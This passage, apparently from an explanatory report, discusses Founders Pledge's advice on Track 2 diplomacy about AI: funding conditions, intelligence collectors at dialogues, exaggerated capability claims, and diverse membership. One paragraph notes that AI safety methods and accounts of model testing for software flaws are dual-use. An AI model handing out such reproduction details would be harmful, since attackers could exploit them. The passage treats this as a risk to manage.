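Founders Pledge does not say how funders can promise money for several years and still hold organisers to account. A funder could promise three years of funding but pay for the third only after seeing evidence that information from the meetings had reached officials. Organisers might then arrange pointless briefings to meet this condition, so the funder should look at what officials did with the information rather than count the briefings.

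### Leaks, disinformation and narrow membership

Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a summary for donors, recommends briefing participants about the risks and choosing organisers with high standards of evidence. It also recommends the familiar precautions of keeping governments informed, questioning participants afterwards, avoiding dangerous topics and demanding evidence for claims. Keeping governments informed also has a legal purpose, because the Logan Act, an American law of 1799, makes some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime.

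It is hard to decide which AI topics are dangerous, because safety methods can also make a system more capable. Founders Pledge gives the example of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which can make it both safer and more useful. An explanation of how testers got a model to find software flaws could also help an attacker do the same. Organisers could have a specialist review presentations in advance and let participants describe what a test found but not how to reproduce it.

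Participants should assume that everything they say will reach an intelligence service. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. An American participant in talks on AI and biology was not worried by this, because spies can get reassurance to a government faster than diplomats can. That works only if participants say nothing they want to keep from the other government.

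Exaggeration may be a greater danger than theft, because it can frighten the other country into racing. If a participant boasts about a secret model, organisers can ask for a demonstration on a test that both sides chose. If the participant refuses, organisers should report to officials that nobody saw any evidence. Founders Pledge also suggests comparing what people say at different dialogues, but finds that organisers coordinate very little.

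Narrow membership could harm both the quality and the reputation of a meeting's proposals. Founders Pledge warns that a dialogue can elevate one group of experts over the rest of a field, and advises funders to support a range of views. AI safety meetings should include researchers who doubt the catastrophic risks, and smaller developers who would have to follow rules that the largest companies helped to write. Those developers might well notice if a safety proposal was also a way to keep them out of the market.

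Founders Pledge also finds a slight liberal bias in some dialogues and recommends inviting more conservatives, partly because Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through the Senate. A more varied group will probably agree on less, but officials in the next administration will have less reason to dismiss what it does agree on as the work of their opponents.
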